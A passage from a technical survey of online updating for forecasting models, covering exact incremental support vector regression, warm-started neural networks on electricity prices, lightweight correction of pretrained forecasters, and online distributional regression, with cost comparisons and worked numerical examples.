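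Martin independently developed a similar exact method in *On-Line Support Vector Machine Regression*. This method can also change the outcome of a sample already in the window, which is useful when a statistics office or grid operator revises its figures.

### What an update costs

Suppose the window holds D samples, s of them on the edge, and the program has stored the kernel values. Finding how fast the edge samples' coefficients change takes about s² multiplications. Finding how fast the errors of the other samples change takes (D − s)s, and revising the stored inverse takes another s². One stage, from one regrouping to the next, therefore takes about

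Ds + s²

multiplications. The number of stages varies from update to update. It is zero if the new outcome falls inside the tube and the departing sample was inside too.

The natural alternative to online updating is a warm-started batch solver. Such solvers usually change two coefficients at a time and then update the errors of all D samples, which takes about 2D multiplications per iteration. The table compares the two methods for D = 1,000.

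| Edge samples | Multiplications in one stage | Solving the edge equations afresh | Solver iterations with the same arithmetic as one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,400 | 2,700 | 10 |
| 100 | 110,000 | 333,000 | 55 |
| 400 | 560,000 | 21 million | 280 |

With 100 edge samples, an update that goes through ten stages takes as much computation as 550 solver iterations. If the warm-started solver converges in fewer iterations, it is faster than the exact update. This is most likely when many samples lie on the edge or when the forecaster accepts a loose stopping tolerance. The solver also has an advantage when new data arrive in batches. If 24 hourly prices arrive together, the exact update requires 24 additions and 24 removals, while the solver needs only one run. *Recursion-Free Online Multiple Incremental/Decremental Analysis Based on Ridge Support Vector Learning* (2016) reduces this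 disadvantage for a ridge variant of the model by processing several samples at once, which made it 2 to 5 times faster on average than its baseline.

The third column of the table matters for accuracy. Gâlmeanu and colleagues solve the edge equations from scratch at each stage because repeated use of the rank-one formula accumulates rounding errors, as it does in recursive least squares. Solving from scratch adds almost no computation with 20 edge samples, but with 400 it would take up most of the computing time, and it would be better to use the rank-one formula and solve from scratch only occasionally.

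Memory is also a limit. A full table of kernel values takes 8 megabytes for 1,000 samples and 800 megabytes for 10,000. How a program stores and retrieves these values also greatly affects speed. In *Incremental Support Vector Learning*, Laskov, Gehl and colleagues made training 5 to 20 times faster by reorganising the storage and arithmetic of an incremental support vector machine.

### The 2003 experiments

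Ma and colleagues used three standard test series: one from a Santa Fe Institute forecasting competition, the artificial, chaotic Mackey-Glass series, and yearly sunspot numbers since 1700. They scaled the data to between −1 and 1, used the last five values as inputs, and set C = 10 and ε = 0.1, with a Gaussian kernel with g = 1. They trained a model on the first half of each series, then forecast the second half one step at a time, either keeping the model fixed or updating it after every outcome.

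| | Santa Fe | Mackey-Glass | Sunspots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data points | 1,000 | 1,500 | 292 |
| Share of samples that are support vectors | 4.5% | 1.5% | 41.8% |
| Mean squared error, fixed | 0.0097 | 0.0036 | 0.0369 |
| Mean squared error, updated | 0.0072 | 0.0034 | 0.0263 |
| MAE, fixed | 0.0665 | 0.0522 | 0.1365 |
| MAE, updated | 0.0588 | 0.0506 | 0.1204 |

Updating reduced the MAE by about 12% on the Santa Fe and sunspot series and by 3% on Mackey-Glass. The small gain on Mackey-Glass is partly due to the settings. Its typical error of 0.05 is well inside a tube of 0.1, so most new samples left the model unchanged. Ma and colleagues did not tune the settings to each series, since they were mainly interested in speed.

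The table compares updating with never updating. Refitting at every step would have given the same errors as updating. It did so in a second experiment, which tested six batch procedures (three solvers, each with a cold and a warm start), but the exact update was generally much faster than all six. The batch solvers also slowed down more on hard problems. When Ma and colleagues varied ε from 0.05 to 0.5 on the sunspot series, the total time for LibSVM, the best of the solvers, varied about a hundredfold, while the total time for the exact update varied less than tenfold.

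In an earlier version of the article, *Accurate Online Support Vector Regression*, building the sunspot model one sample at a time took 4.34 seconds, or roughly 15 milliseconds per sample, while a single batch fit with a Matlab toolbox took 143.06 seconds. This 33-fold difference is mostly due to the slow toolbox, and the article predicts that the exact update would be slower than a good solver for a one-off fit. Its other comparison is more persuasive because the update was faster than LibSVM when both had to produce a new model at every step, even though the update was written in Matlab and LibSVM in C++, normally a much faster language.

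The 2003 article's main timings are for solvers rewritten in Matlab, except for one with a core in C, and Ma and colleagues warn that such results depend on the details of the code. Matlab was slow at loops of many small steps, which LibSVM relies on, so a modern warm-started solver could be far more competitive. All the forecasting tests used an expanding window. Ma and colleagues describe the rolling version, which removes the oldest sample before adding the next, but leave testing it to future work.

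The removal step can also speed up leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each sample from a model fitted to all the others. Removing a sample inside the tube leaves the model unchanged, so only support vectors require an update. On two data sets, one of car fuel consumption and one of Boston house prices, about 40% of samples were support vectors, and this method was much faster than refitting with LibSVM. Leave-one-out cross-validation is a poor test for time series, as is cross-validation with random parts.

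### When the settings no longer suit the data

An exact update gives the same model as a refit with the same C, ε and kernel, so both forecast poorly when those settings no longer suit the data. German electricity prices peaked around August 2022, during the energy crisis, and later returned to their usual range. Settings chosen in a calm year would have failed at the peak because most outcomes would have fallen outside the ε-tube, and the limit C on each coefficient would have kept the forecasts from moving far enough. Settings chosen at the peak would make the tube so wide that the model would hardly react to ordinary price movements.

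Omitaomu and colleagues (2011), in *Online Support Vector Regression with Varying Parameters for Time-Dependent Data*, use a weight function to adjust the settings automatically between a lower and an upper bound. They compared this with the 2003 method, which keeps the settings fixed, on two benchmark series and on sensor data from a nuclear power plant, and concluded that varying settings suit time-dependent data better. They did not compare it with a model refitted with newly chosen settings, which is the alternative most forecasters would consider.

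Gâlmeanu and colleagues show how to change C without refitting. The coefficients of samples outside the tube change with C, those of the samples on its edge adjust to compensate, and the program regroups samples as it does when adding a sample. Changing the kernel's width is harder because it alters every kernel value, so it requires a refit.

They also compared their method with a standard batch fit on four data sets, none of them a forecasting task. Their method's RMSE was the same on two, lower on one (0.14 against 0.16) and higher on the other (0.12 against 0.07). An exact update should match a batch fit with the same settings, so these gaps probably arose because cross-validation picked different settings for each method. If so, the choice of settings can change the error this much even when the updating is exact.

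Another response is to make time one of the inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, samples from distant dates then count as dissimilar even if their other inputs match, so old samples gradually lose influence. Kaneko and Funatsu (2013) used such an online support vector regression to estimate quantities in chemical plants that are hard to measure directly. Its predictions were accurate through changes over time, but finding suitable hyperparameters was a problem, and they compared three selection methods on accuracy and computing time.

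### Updating only when the pattern changes

The 2003 method processes every observation, including those that merely repeat what the model already contains. Liu and Zio, in *An Adaptive Online Learning Approach for Support Vector Regression*, update only when an observation passes one of two tests. The first measures how well the samples already in the model can represent the new inputs:

1 − K_SNᵀ K_SS⁻¹ K_SN / K_NN,

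where S now stands for the samples in the model and N for the new one. The result is 0 if a combination of existing samples reproduces the new one exactly in the kernel's terms, and 1 if it resembles none of them. Above a threshold, the new sample joins the model. Below it, the second test looks at the forecast error. If the error is large, the relationship has probably changed, and the new sample replaces a related one that has contributed little to recent versions of the model. If the error is small, nothing changes.

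Liu and Zio applied this to the leak flow from a seal in a nuclear plant's coolant pump, forecasting one day ahead from ten past values. They trained on 300 observations from a stable period and tested on 500 in which the leak was growing. The model started with 11 samples, then added 3 and made 53 single-sample replacements during the test, so 444 observations required no update. The mean squared error was 0.0011, and the online stage took 8.9 seconds.

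They did not compare their method with full refitting, but one of their benchmarks was an incremental support vector regression that added every observation and dropped none. If its updates were exact, this benchmark was equivalent to refitting on an expanding window with fixed settings. Its accuracy was comparable to their method's, but it took far longer, so skipping most of the updates seems to have had little effect on accuracy here.

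The error of 0.0011 is probably optimistic, because Liu and Zio appear to have chosen the kernel width and the first threshold after seeing how each affected the test error. In their tests on artificial series, the models trained on noisy outcomes but learned from noise-free ones during the test period, which favours methods that follow each new value closely.

### Approximate kernel methods

Methods that need less computation do not maintain the KKT conditions. NORMA takes one gradient descent step on a kernel model for each observation. It multiplies every old coefficient by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is a penalty. The new sample gets a coefficient of η if the outcome lies above the tube, −η if it lies below and 0 if it lies inside. The shrinking works like a forgetting factor, and the program can discard samples once their coefficients become negligible. An update takes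 one pass through the stored samples, but NORMA never rechecks whether an old sample still lies outside the tube.

Kernel recursive least squares replaces the tube with squared errors, so the least-squares updating formulas apply. Every sample would then have a nonzero coefficient, and the matrices would keep growing. To prevent this, the method keeps a small dictionary of samples and adds a new one only if those already in it can't represent it, much like Liu and Zio's first test. With m samples in the dictionary, an update takes on the order of m² operations. A later version adds forgetting and a limit on the dictionary's size.

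Liu and Zio included both methods in their leak-flow test. The forgetting version of kernel recursive least squares, with 200 samples and φ = 0.999, was about as fast as their method but slightly less accurate. On the artificial series, it was slightly more accurate than theirs, but its errors varied more with the amount of noise.

NORMA was the least accurate, and it got worse as the test went on. Its learning rate was 0.000005, while the coefficients in its starting model could be as large as 10,000, so new samples had almost no influence. This combination would handicap any gradient method. A fairer trial would have started NORMA from coefficients on the same scale as its corrections.

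### Forecasting electricity prices, traffic and volatility

Zhou, Gao and Guan (2004), in *Application of accurate online support vector regression in energy price forecast*, used the exact update a year after it was published to keep an electricity price model current as market participants changed their behaviour. Yan, Tian and colleagues (2012), in *Online incremental regression for electricity price prediction*, the example that El Mahtout and Ziel cite, applied an online support vector regression that can also remove old data. They tested it on a public benchmark against other common regression methods, call the results promising, and say that the method needs less memory and computation than batch fitting. This comparison can't show whether updating was as accurate as refitting, because the models differ in much more than how often they change.

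The same difficulty affects a related study. In *A novel online kernel ridge to forecast next-day electricity price*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2018) used kernel ridge regression on a sliding window. This method combines a kernel with squared errors and a ridge penalty. They report much higher accuracy with less computation than a classical time-series model, a random forest and a support vector regression. The gain could come from the sliding window, the squared errors or the way the model handles all the prices in a period together.

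Online updating is attractive in road traffic forecasting because the model can adapt within the day. *Online-SVR for short-term traffic flow prediction under typical and atypical traffic conditions* applies online support vector regression to crashes, bad weather, roadworks and holidays as well as normal days, because most earlier work had covered only normal conditions. Jeong, Byon and colleagues, in *Supervised weighting-online learning algorithm for short-term traffic flow prediction*, give recent observations more weight, as more useful for predicting the next few minutes. The exact method can do this by giving each sample its own limit C and lowering it with age. But every limit then changes at every step, so the program has to adjust the coefficients of all samples outside the tube, even when the newest outcome falls inside it.

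*Online Adaptive Machine Learning Based Algorithm for Implied Volatility Surface Modeling* (2017) applies selective updating to option prices. It models implied volatility, the level of future price variation that an option's price implies, and adds or replaces support vectors using rules similar to Liu and Zio's. This keeps the model small, which is useful when quotes arrive continuously.

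## Updating a neural network from its previous weights

Least squares, the lasso and support vector regression generally have a single best fit, so an update can arrive at the same model as a refit. A neural network has no single best fit. Forecasters usually update one by training it a little further on recent data, starting from its previous weights (a warm start). The result depends on those weights and on how long the training lasts.

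### Why a network has no exact update

A network with one hidden layer computes

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is a nonlinear function such as max(z, 0), and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ hold the weights that training adjusts. Each hidden neuron produces one entry of σ(W₁x + b₁), and the forecast is a weighted sum of these entries. If W₁ and b₁ stayed fixed, the forecaster could treat the hidden neurons as ordinary regressors and update the other weights exactly by recursive least squares.

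But training also changes W₁ and b₁, which makes the stored sums out of date. Suppose a hidden neuron computes max(x − 3, 0), so its output is zero for every past observation with x below 3. If training lowers the threshold to 2, the neuron becomes active for observations between 2 and 3. Those observations added zero to the neuron's entries in the old Gram matrix, so the forecaster needs the data again to recompute them.

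Even training on all the data in a window can produce many different sets of weights. Some give identical forecasts, such as the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ sets obtained by renumbering 20 hidden neurons. But different random starting weights can also lead to networks that forecast differently, and most forecasters stop training before it reaches a minimum. Since two full refits on the same window can therefore produce different forecasts, a forecaster can ask only that an updated network forecast about as well as a refitted one.

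### Further training as a kind of forgetting

The effect of a warm start on a model's memory is easiest to see with an average. In the five-day example at the start, the old estimate was 50 and the latest five days averaged 52. Gradient descent on the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the estimate and 52 at each step. The estimate is 51.3 after 10 steps and 52.0 after 60.

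If training stops after 10 steps, the new estimate keeps 35% of its weight on the previous estimate, which itself depends partly on the one before. The influence of earlier windows therefore fades gradually, as it does with a forgetting factor. A network trained briefly each day on a short window can depend on data much older than that window. No single φ describes this fading, because training changes some combinations of network weights much faster than others.

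The same settings can move the estimate far too much when the update uses less data. If the forecaster took the 10 steps on only the newest day, when the value was 58, the estimate would jump from 50 to 55.2.

### The risk of a warm start

Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* that warm-started networks often perform worse on new data than networks trained from scratch. They trained image classifiers to convergence on half of a data set, then on all of it, and compared them with classifiers trained on all of it from random weights. The table shows the percentage of unseen images each model classified correctly on two standard data sets, one of small photographs and one of house numbers.

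| Model | Photographs, fresh start | Photographs, warm start | House numbers, fresh start | House numbers, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network | 78.0 | 74.4 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network | 39.4 | 36.1 | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 | 22.4 | 22.2 |

Starting from the previous weights hardly hurt logistic regression, as one would expect of a model with a single best fit. The deep networks fitted their training images equally well from previous weights or new random ones, so a forecaster who looked only at training error would miss the loss in test accuracy. When new images arrived 1,000 at a time, that loss increased as the data grew.

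Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as it did from random weights. The final weights also had little correlation with the starting ones, so training had effectively erased the warm start. According to Ash and Adams, the problem arises because a warm-started network already fits the old images, so the new ones produce much larger gradients and dominate training.

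A remedy called "shrink and perturb" multiplies every old weight by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before training resumes. With a factor of 0.6, the network was as accurate as one trained from scratch and took much less time to train.

Later work on images mostly confirms the problem but makes it look more manageable. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that shrink and perturb improves accuracy on new data, while methods that only speed up the fit to the training data do not. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) closed the gap between warm and fresh starts by resetting the learning rate, which usually falls during training. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that in most small networks, a penalty on the weights was enough to make warm starts generally better than fresh ones.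 The penalty did not help a much larger network, and Ash and Adams had also found penalties insufficient for their 18-layer network.

Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, trained a network on 70 classes of images and then added 30 more. Continuing to train the same network gave 65.3% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for training from scratch. They then combined shrink and perturb with a penalty that pulls weights towards their original random values, less frequent use of the easiest and hardest old images, and a learning rate that fell faster. The combination matched the accuracy of training from scratch with 2.7 times less computation. The method needs all the old data, which a forecaster with a rolling window usually has.

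A network may also become less able to learn after many rounds of training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, show that this depends heavily on how abruptly the task changes. They repeatedly gave a set of handwritten digits new random labels. When the labels changed all at once, a network's accuracy on its training data fell from 100% to chance after 50 changes. When they phased in the new labels in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect.

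A rolling window of 730 days changes by one row a day, so it resembles the gradual case more than the abrupt one. The comparison is less reassuring for a very short window or after a sudden change in the market. None of these experiments involved forecasting, where networks are often small and old data can become misleading. Both differences could favour a warm start.

### A long first fit and short daily updates

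El Mahtout and Ziel tested warm starts on day-ahead electricity prices in Germany and Spain, using a scheme they call partial online learning. Their main network forecasts all 24 hourly prices together. Its linear part relates each price to about 15 regressors, such as earlier prices, fuel prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. It also has a hidden layer that can capture nonlinear relationships and interactions.

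1. Start from random weights and train for 60 epochs on an initial window. An epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. Forecast the next day's prices.
3. When those prices are known, keep the weights and train for 10 more epochs on an update window of recent days.
4. Return to step 2.

The first fit and the updates have separate settings. El Mahtout and Ziel fixed the numbers of epochs in advance and tuned the rest.

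| Setting | First fit | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 60 | 10 |
| Window, in days | 30 to 730 | 1 to 365 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Each of two penalties on the weights | 0.00001 to 0.01 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |

With an initial window of 730 days and an update window of 90, the first fit would process 43,800 daily rows and each update would process 900, counting rows again in each epoch. Updates process fewer rows because they use a shorter window and run for fewer epochs.

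The test covered 730 days, from January 2023 to January 2025, with daily updates. To measure the effect of the scheme, El Mahtout and Ziel also trained three versions of the same kind of network from random weights each day. The table gives the results for Germany, with errors in euros per megawatt-hour.

| Daily training | MAE | RMSE | Seconds for 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start, 10 epochs | 12.39 | 23.37 | 39 |
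| Fresh start, number of epochs tuned | 12.78 | 23.72 | 278 |
| Fresh start, 10 epochs | 12.81 | 23.90 | 204 |
| Fresh start, 60 epochs | 14.05 | 26.69 | 16 |

The scheme reduced the MAE by 3% compared with the best fresh start and took a seventh of the time. El Mahtout and Ziel note that this differs from what Ash and Adams found. The small network and the penalties on its weights may explain why warm starts did no harm. The gain in accuracy could come from the longer memory that old weights provide.

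The last row looks odd because 60 epochs from scratch took less time than 10 epochs from a warm start. El Mahtout and Ziel tuned each version separately, so the versions can differ in window length and network size, and the one in the last row probably ended up with a short window or a small network. The run times of the four versions therefore don't isolate the effect of a warm start.

The fresh-start versions also use one group of settings throughout, so they remove both the warm start and the separate settings for updates. A warm start with a single group of settings would have shown which of the two matters more. The table doesn't show how much the results vary with the random starting weights, so a difference of 0.39 euros is hard to judge.

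The scheme saves only about a third of a second a day in live use, but it saves hours in tuning. At the speeds in the table, running 500 candidates through two years of data would take about 39 hours with the best fresh start and 5.5 hours with the scheme.

### Why the newest day is not enough

El Mahtout and Ziel also varied one setting at a time and kept the others at their tuned values. The length of the first window and the number of epochs in the first fit made little difference, as one would expect, since later updates gradually replace what the first fit learned. The update settings mattered much more. Longer update windows and more epochs per update generally lowered the error and increased the run time.

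With an update window of one day, the MAE rose to 27, though the whole test took less than four seconds. That error was more than double that of the tuned scheme, but still lower than that of a naive forecast. Repeating the price from the previous day or week would have given an MAE of about 36.5.

Single-day updates probably work better than this result suggests. The test used a learning rate, penalties and 10 epochs chosen for a longer window, and the example with the average shows that such settings can make updates far too large when they use only one day of data. A smaller learning rate would have made the test fairer.

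Scaling may also have contributed, because El Mahtout and Ziel rescale the variables in every training window. A one-day window contains only one gas price, so it has no usable standard deviation to divide by. Very short update windows therefore need scaling values computed from a longer history.

### How much of the advantage comes from updating

The study's main comparison is with three established methods. The first, LEAR, is a linear model with many regressors and a lasso penalty. The second is a deep neural network (DNN) with two hidden layers. El Mahtout and Ziel refitted both daily on two years of data. The third is an additive model with online updates. The table also includes an ensemble of ten networks that gives more weight to those that have recently forecast well.

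| Model | Germany, MAE | Germany, RMSE | Germany, run time | Spain, MAE | Spain, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial online network | 12.39 | 23.37 | 39 seconds | 11.69 | 15.94 |
| Ensemble with the lowest MAE | 11.55 | 22.51 | up to 6 minutes | 10.79 | 14.84 |
| DNN | 13.95 | 24.97 | 4.5 hours | 12.54 | 16.93 |
| Online additive model | 15.34 | 27.35 | 9.5 minutes | 13.13 | 17.22 |
| LEAR | 16.16 | 26.57 | 1.5 to 2 hours | 13.24 | 17.77 |

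In Germany, the single network's MAE was 1.56 euros lower than the DNN's. When the same kind of network was trained from scratch every day, its MAE was still 1.17 euros lower, so about three quarters of the improvement did not depend on warm starts. Most of the speedup also came from changing the network. Replacing the DNN with the network trained from scratch made the test about 58 times faster, and partial online learning made it another seven times faster.

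The two networks differ in many other ways. The DNN combines wind and solar power in one regressor and always trains on two years of data, while the partial online network can use a much shorter window. El Mahtout and Ziel also tuned the DNN on only the 42 weeks before the test and without daily refits, while they tuned their own network on two years of daily updates. Both setups are reasonable, but their differences make it impossible to credit the whole gap in accuracy to updating. Nor is updating online enough to beat the refitted DNN, since the additive model also updates online and was less accurate.

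### The energy crisis

A second test on German prices ran for three years from January 2021. El Mahtout and Ziel chose the settings using data from the preceding year, which was calm, and kept them throughout. They shortened the training windows of LEAR and the DNN to one year because less history was available. The table shows the MAE before, during and after the energy crisis, which they date from September 2021 to mid-January 2023.

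| Model | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial online network | 6.19 | 24.81 | 12.27 |
| DNN | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 |
| Online additive model | 7.21 | 33.11 | 16.34 |
| LEAR | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 |

All the models did much worse during the crisis, but the partial online network still performed best, even though its settings came from a calm year. It had also been updated daily for two years before the final period, with no clear sign that it had become less able to learn.

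The network's advantage over the DNN grew from 6% before the crisis to 17% during it and 31% afterwards, which suggests that forgetting old data faster helped. In early 2023, a one-year window still consisted mostly of crisis prices, so a daily refit on that window had to fit conditions that no longer applied. A refit on a shorter window might have recovered much of the difference, but the crisis test did not include one.

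The network's advantage in accuracy was again small in a calmer market, PJM in the eastern United States. On prices from 2017 and 2018, its MAE was 2.94, 5% lower than the DNN's 3.08. The network took 64 seconds, while the DNN took more than two hours.

### The same scheme on river flow

El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Fast Training of Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Forecasting via Expert Loss Integration*, applied partial online learning to a mixture of experts. This kind of model has several small networks, called experts, and a gate, which is another set of weights that sets how much each expert contributes to a given forecast. An expert that contributes little normally learns slowly, because its training signal shrinks with its share. They therefore also train each expert on its own errors, and they direct some experts towards the most recent part of the window.

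They tested a mixture of one linear expert and three small networks on the daily flow of the Saugeen River in Canada, using the previous nine days as inputs. The rolling test took about 2 seconds with partial online learning and 13.8 seconds without it, so the scheme again made training about seven times faster. Even without the scheme, the mixture took about half as long as the fastest benchmark, which took 27.8 seconds.

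Its average MAE over ten random starts was 7.6. An ordinary feed-forward network without the scheme had an MAE of 9.0, and the closest benchmark was less than 1% behind. The evidence on accuracy is thin because the test covered only the last 30 days of a series with 23,741 daily observations, and the settings came from the 30 days before that. The comparison with and without partial online learning covers only run time, so it doesn't show how the updates affected accuracy.

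When El Mahtout and Ziel trained the feed-forward network once and forecast the whole month, its MAE was 21.4. In the rolling test, its MAE fell to 9.0. Much of that improvement probably came from newer inputs, such as the latest river level, and not from retraining.

### Correcting a pretrained forecaster without retraining it

A forecaster can also correct a network's output without changing its weights. This suits pretrained forecasting models, often called foundation models, which learn from large collections of data and can forecast series they have never seen. Retraining them takes a lot of computation, but without some adjustment they can fit a particular series poorly. In the first, train-once test on the Saugeen River, two such models had scaled errors of 1.96 and 2.13, compared with 1.40 for the mixture of experts.

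In *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025) present AdapTS, which keeps the pretrained model frozen and averages its forecasts with those of a linear model that learns from the series as it arrives. The linear model predicts the next 30, 96 or 336 values from the last 520. It has a ridge penalty and drops the fastest tenth of the fluctuations in the data to save time. Every 200 steps, it uses the Woodbury formula to add the new observations, which gives the same coefficients as refitting on all the data seen so far.

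Using the formula instead of recomputing the inverse made fitting and forecasting only about 25% faster in a test with 84 updates, because a block of 200 observations is not small relative to 520 inputs.

The method also updates the weights in the average. If A and B are the accumulated errors of the pretrained and linear models, the pretrained model's weight is

e^(−A/2) / (e^(−A/2) + e^(−B/2)).

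Suppose the linear model's error is lower by 0.2 at each update. The pretrained model's weight falls from 50% to 38% after 5 updates and to below 1% after 50. If the pretrained model then becomes better by the same amount, its weight needs another 50 updates to return to 50%. AdapTS avoids this delay by also computing a fast weight from only the last five updates and combining it with this slow weight according to which has worked better.

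Lee and colleagues tested five pretrained models on nine data sets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. They measured accuracy with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's error by that of a simple seasonal forecast. AdapTS reduced the average error in all 129 combinations of model, data set and forecast length. Many reductions were small, such as 0.930 to 0.911, but the largest roughly halved the error. A plain average with equal weights performed poorly, so adjusting the weights was important.

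They also compared AdapTS with fine-tuning, which trains the pretrained model itself further on the new series. They used TTM, a small model that already had an efficient fine-tuning procedure. The table shows results averaged over four series of electricity transformer data and three forecast lengths.

| Method | MASE | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, unchanged | 1.704 | – |
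| Fine-tuned once, after 2,000 steps | 1.837 | – |
| Fine-tuned every 200 steps | 1.746 | 911.52 |
| Unchanged model with AdapTS | 1.673 | 0.38 |

Fine-tuning made the forecasts worse than leaving the model alone, and repeating it recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Each round used at most a few hundred stored and recent examples, so this result is not evidence against fine-tuning with more data or better settings. The study does show that a small linear correction can be safer and require about 2,400 times less computation. The pretrained models date from 2024, and newer ones may leave less error for a linear model to correct.

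ADAPT-Z, a method from 2026, adjusts a network's internal features as data arrive. In the river-flow test, it was slower and less accurate than the mixture of experts, though the comparison again covered only 30 days.

The update schedule in AdapTS suits data that arrive hourly or faster. AdapTS leaves the linear model out of its forecasts for the first five updates, or 1,000 steps. That is about six weeks of hourly data but nearly three years of daily data. A forecaster with a daily series should therefore fit the linear model to past data before starting and update it in much smaller blocks.

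## Updating a model of the whole predictive distribution

The models discussed so far forecast a single number. A trader who wants to limit losses also needs to know how far the price could end up from that number, and this varies from day to day. Distributional regression forecasts the whole distribution by using a separate regression for each of its parameters. Hirsch and colleagues developed a way to update such a model one observation at a time, without keeping the old data. With a lasso penalty, the updated models were almost as accurate as models refitted daily, but the most flexible one broke down without the penalty.

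### One regression for each parameter

A normal distribution has two parameters, a location (its mean) and a scale (its variance or standard deviation). Other distributions add shape parameters. The Student-t has one, the degrees of freedom, which determines how often extreme values occur, and Johnson's S_U has two.

In a distributional regression, every parameter of the distribution can depend on the regressors, not just the mean as in an ordinary regression. A forecast of strong wind, for example, may lower the expected price and also widen the range around it. The standard framework is the generalized additive model for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS), which Rigby and Stasinopoulos introduced in 2005. *Distributional Refinement Network* (2024) describes it as a set of regression functions, one for each parameter, with a far wider choice of distributions than earlier generalized linear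 models allowed.

The equation for parameter k is

g_k(θ_k) = xᵀβ_k,

where the link function g_k keeps the parameter within its permitted range. With a log link, for example, the regression predicts log σ², so the variance is positive whatever the coefficients are. If log σ² is 3 on a calm day and 4 on a windy one, the variances are 20 and 55.

In the German data, Hirsch and colleagues found that prices were most volatile when the residual load (the demand left over after wind and solar power) was very low or very high. A model with constant variance would give prediction intervals that are too narrow on those days and too wide on the rest.

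### Fitting the model in batch

The forecaster knows neither the mean nor the variance of each past day, so the program alternates between two regressions, a method called iteratively reweighted least squares. The first takes the current variance estimates as known and estimates the mean by ordinary weighted regression. The second takes the current mean estimates as known and estimates the variance by fitting a regression to the squared errors. For a normal distribution whose mean and variance are both linear in the regressors, the two regressions are as follows.

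| Equation | Working response | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | y | 1/σ² |
| Variance | (y − μ)² | 1/(2σ⁴) |

Both weights are one over the variance of the response. A price has variance σ², and the squared error of a normal variable has variance 2σ⁴. A full fit goes like this:

1. Start from a rough guess, such as the same variance for every day.
2. Regress the prices on the regressors with weights 1/σ², which gives new means.
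3. Regress the squared errors on the regressors with weights 1/(2σ⁴), which gives new variances. These change the weights, so repeat the step until the variances settle.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the likelihood no longer improves.

Other distributions and links use the same procedure with different responses and weights. Write η for the current value of xᵀβ_k, u for the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to η, and w for minus the expected second derivative. The working response is then

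z = η + u/w,

and its weight is w. For the normal mean, u = (y − μ)/σ² and w = 1/σ², so z = μ + (y − μ) = y, as in the table. With a log link for the variance, the weight is ½ on every day and the response is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ² − 1.

The procedure works with any weighted regression method, including the lasso, so Hirsch and colleagues replace the batch regression with an online one.

The mean and variance equations also depend on each other. If the mean equation is poor, its mistakes end up in the squared errors, and the variance equation fits them as volatility. A poor variance equation does less damage to the mean, because it only gives some days too much or too little weight.

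### The update step by step

For each parameter, the program stores a Gram matrix G_k, a vector h_k and the latest coefficients. When a new observation arrives, it does the following.

1. Use the old coefficients to compute every parameter of the new day's distribution.
2. Starting with the location, compute the new day's working response z and weight w.
3. Add the new day to the stored sums: G_new = φG_k + w x xᵀ and h_new = φh_k + w x z.
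4. Estimate the coefficients from G_new and h_new, by online coordinate descent if there is a lasso penalty, and choose the penalty.
5. Recompute the parameter for the new day and repeat steps 2 to 4 until it settles. Then do the same for the next parameter.
6. Cycle through all the parameters until the likelihood stops changing, then store the final sums.

In step 3, the program must always start from the sums it stored after the previous day. If it started from the sums from the previous iteration, it would count the new day several times. The coefficients from the previous iteration, however, make good starting values.

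Without a penalty, a model with K parameters and J regressors needs to store K(J² + 2J) numbers, however long it runs. With four parameters and 50 regressors, that is 10,400 numbers.

Hirsch and colleagues choose each equation's penalty from that equation's squared errors, treating the errors as normally distributed. They also tried using the full likelihood, which is more principled because the errors of a variance equation are far from normal. This took 7 to 12 times as long and gave very similar results.

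A programmer working from both papers on this method should check the notation, because Hirsch uses γ for the forgetting factor itself, while the earlier paper uses it for the share forgotten at each step. Hirsch's printed formula for updating the sums also leaves out the weight w.

### Why the update is only approximate

An update cannot reweight past days as a refit does, because those days are already included in G and h. Only forgetting changes their weights.

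Suppose a model estimates a constant mean, with one variance for calm days and another for windy days. After two days, both variance estimates are 100. The forecaster then uses the third day's data to raise the estimate for windy days to 400. The table uses these variances without deriving them.

| Day | Price | Weight in the update | Weight in a refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, calm | 50 | 1/100 | 1/100 |
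| 2, windy | 60 | 1/100 | 1/400 |
| 3, windy | 40 | 1/400 | 1/400 |
| Estimated mean | | 53.3 | 50.0 |

The refit estimates that day 2 was as unreliable as day 3 and gives both the same weight. The update leaves day 2 with four times the weight of day 3, which pulls the mean towards 60.

In the variance equation, the update also freezes the working responses. After two days the estimated mean was 55, so the update stored a squared error of 25 for day 2. With the refit's mean of 50, that squared error is 100. The weights also differ more than in the mean equation, because 1/(2σ⁴) falls by a factor of 16 when the variance rises fourfold. A log link keeps the weights constant, but its working response contains the old variance estimate, so the update is still approximate.

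Frozen weights matter most when volatility changes. In a model with constant variance, a refit weights all days equally. If the standard deviation doubles and its estimate also doubles, an update gives each new day a quarter of the weight of an old one in the mean equation. The model therefore learns slowly from turbulent days, when the market may be changing. When volatility falls, new days get more weight than old ones and the model adapts quickly.

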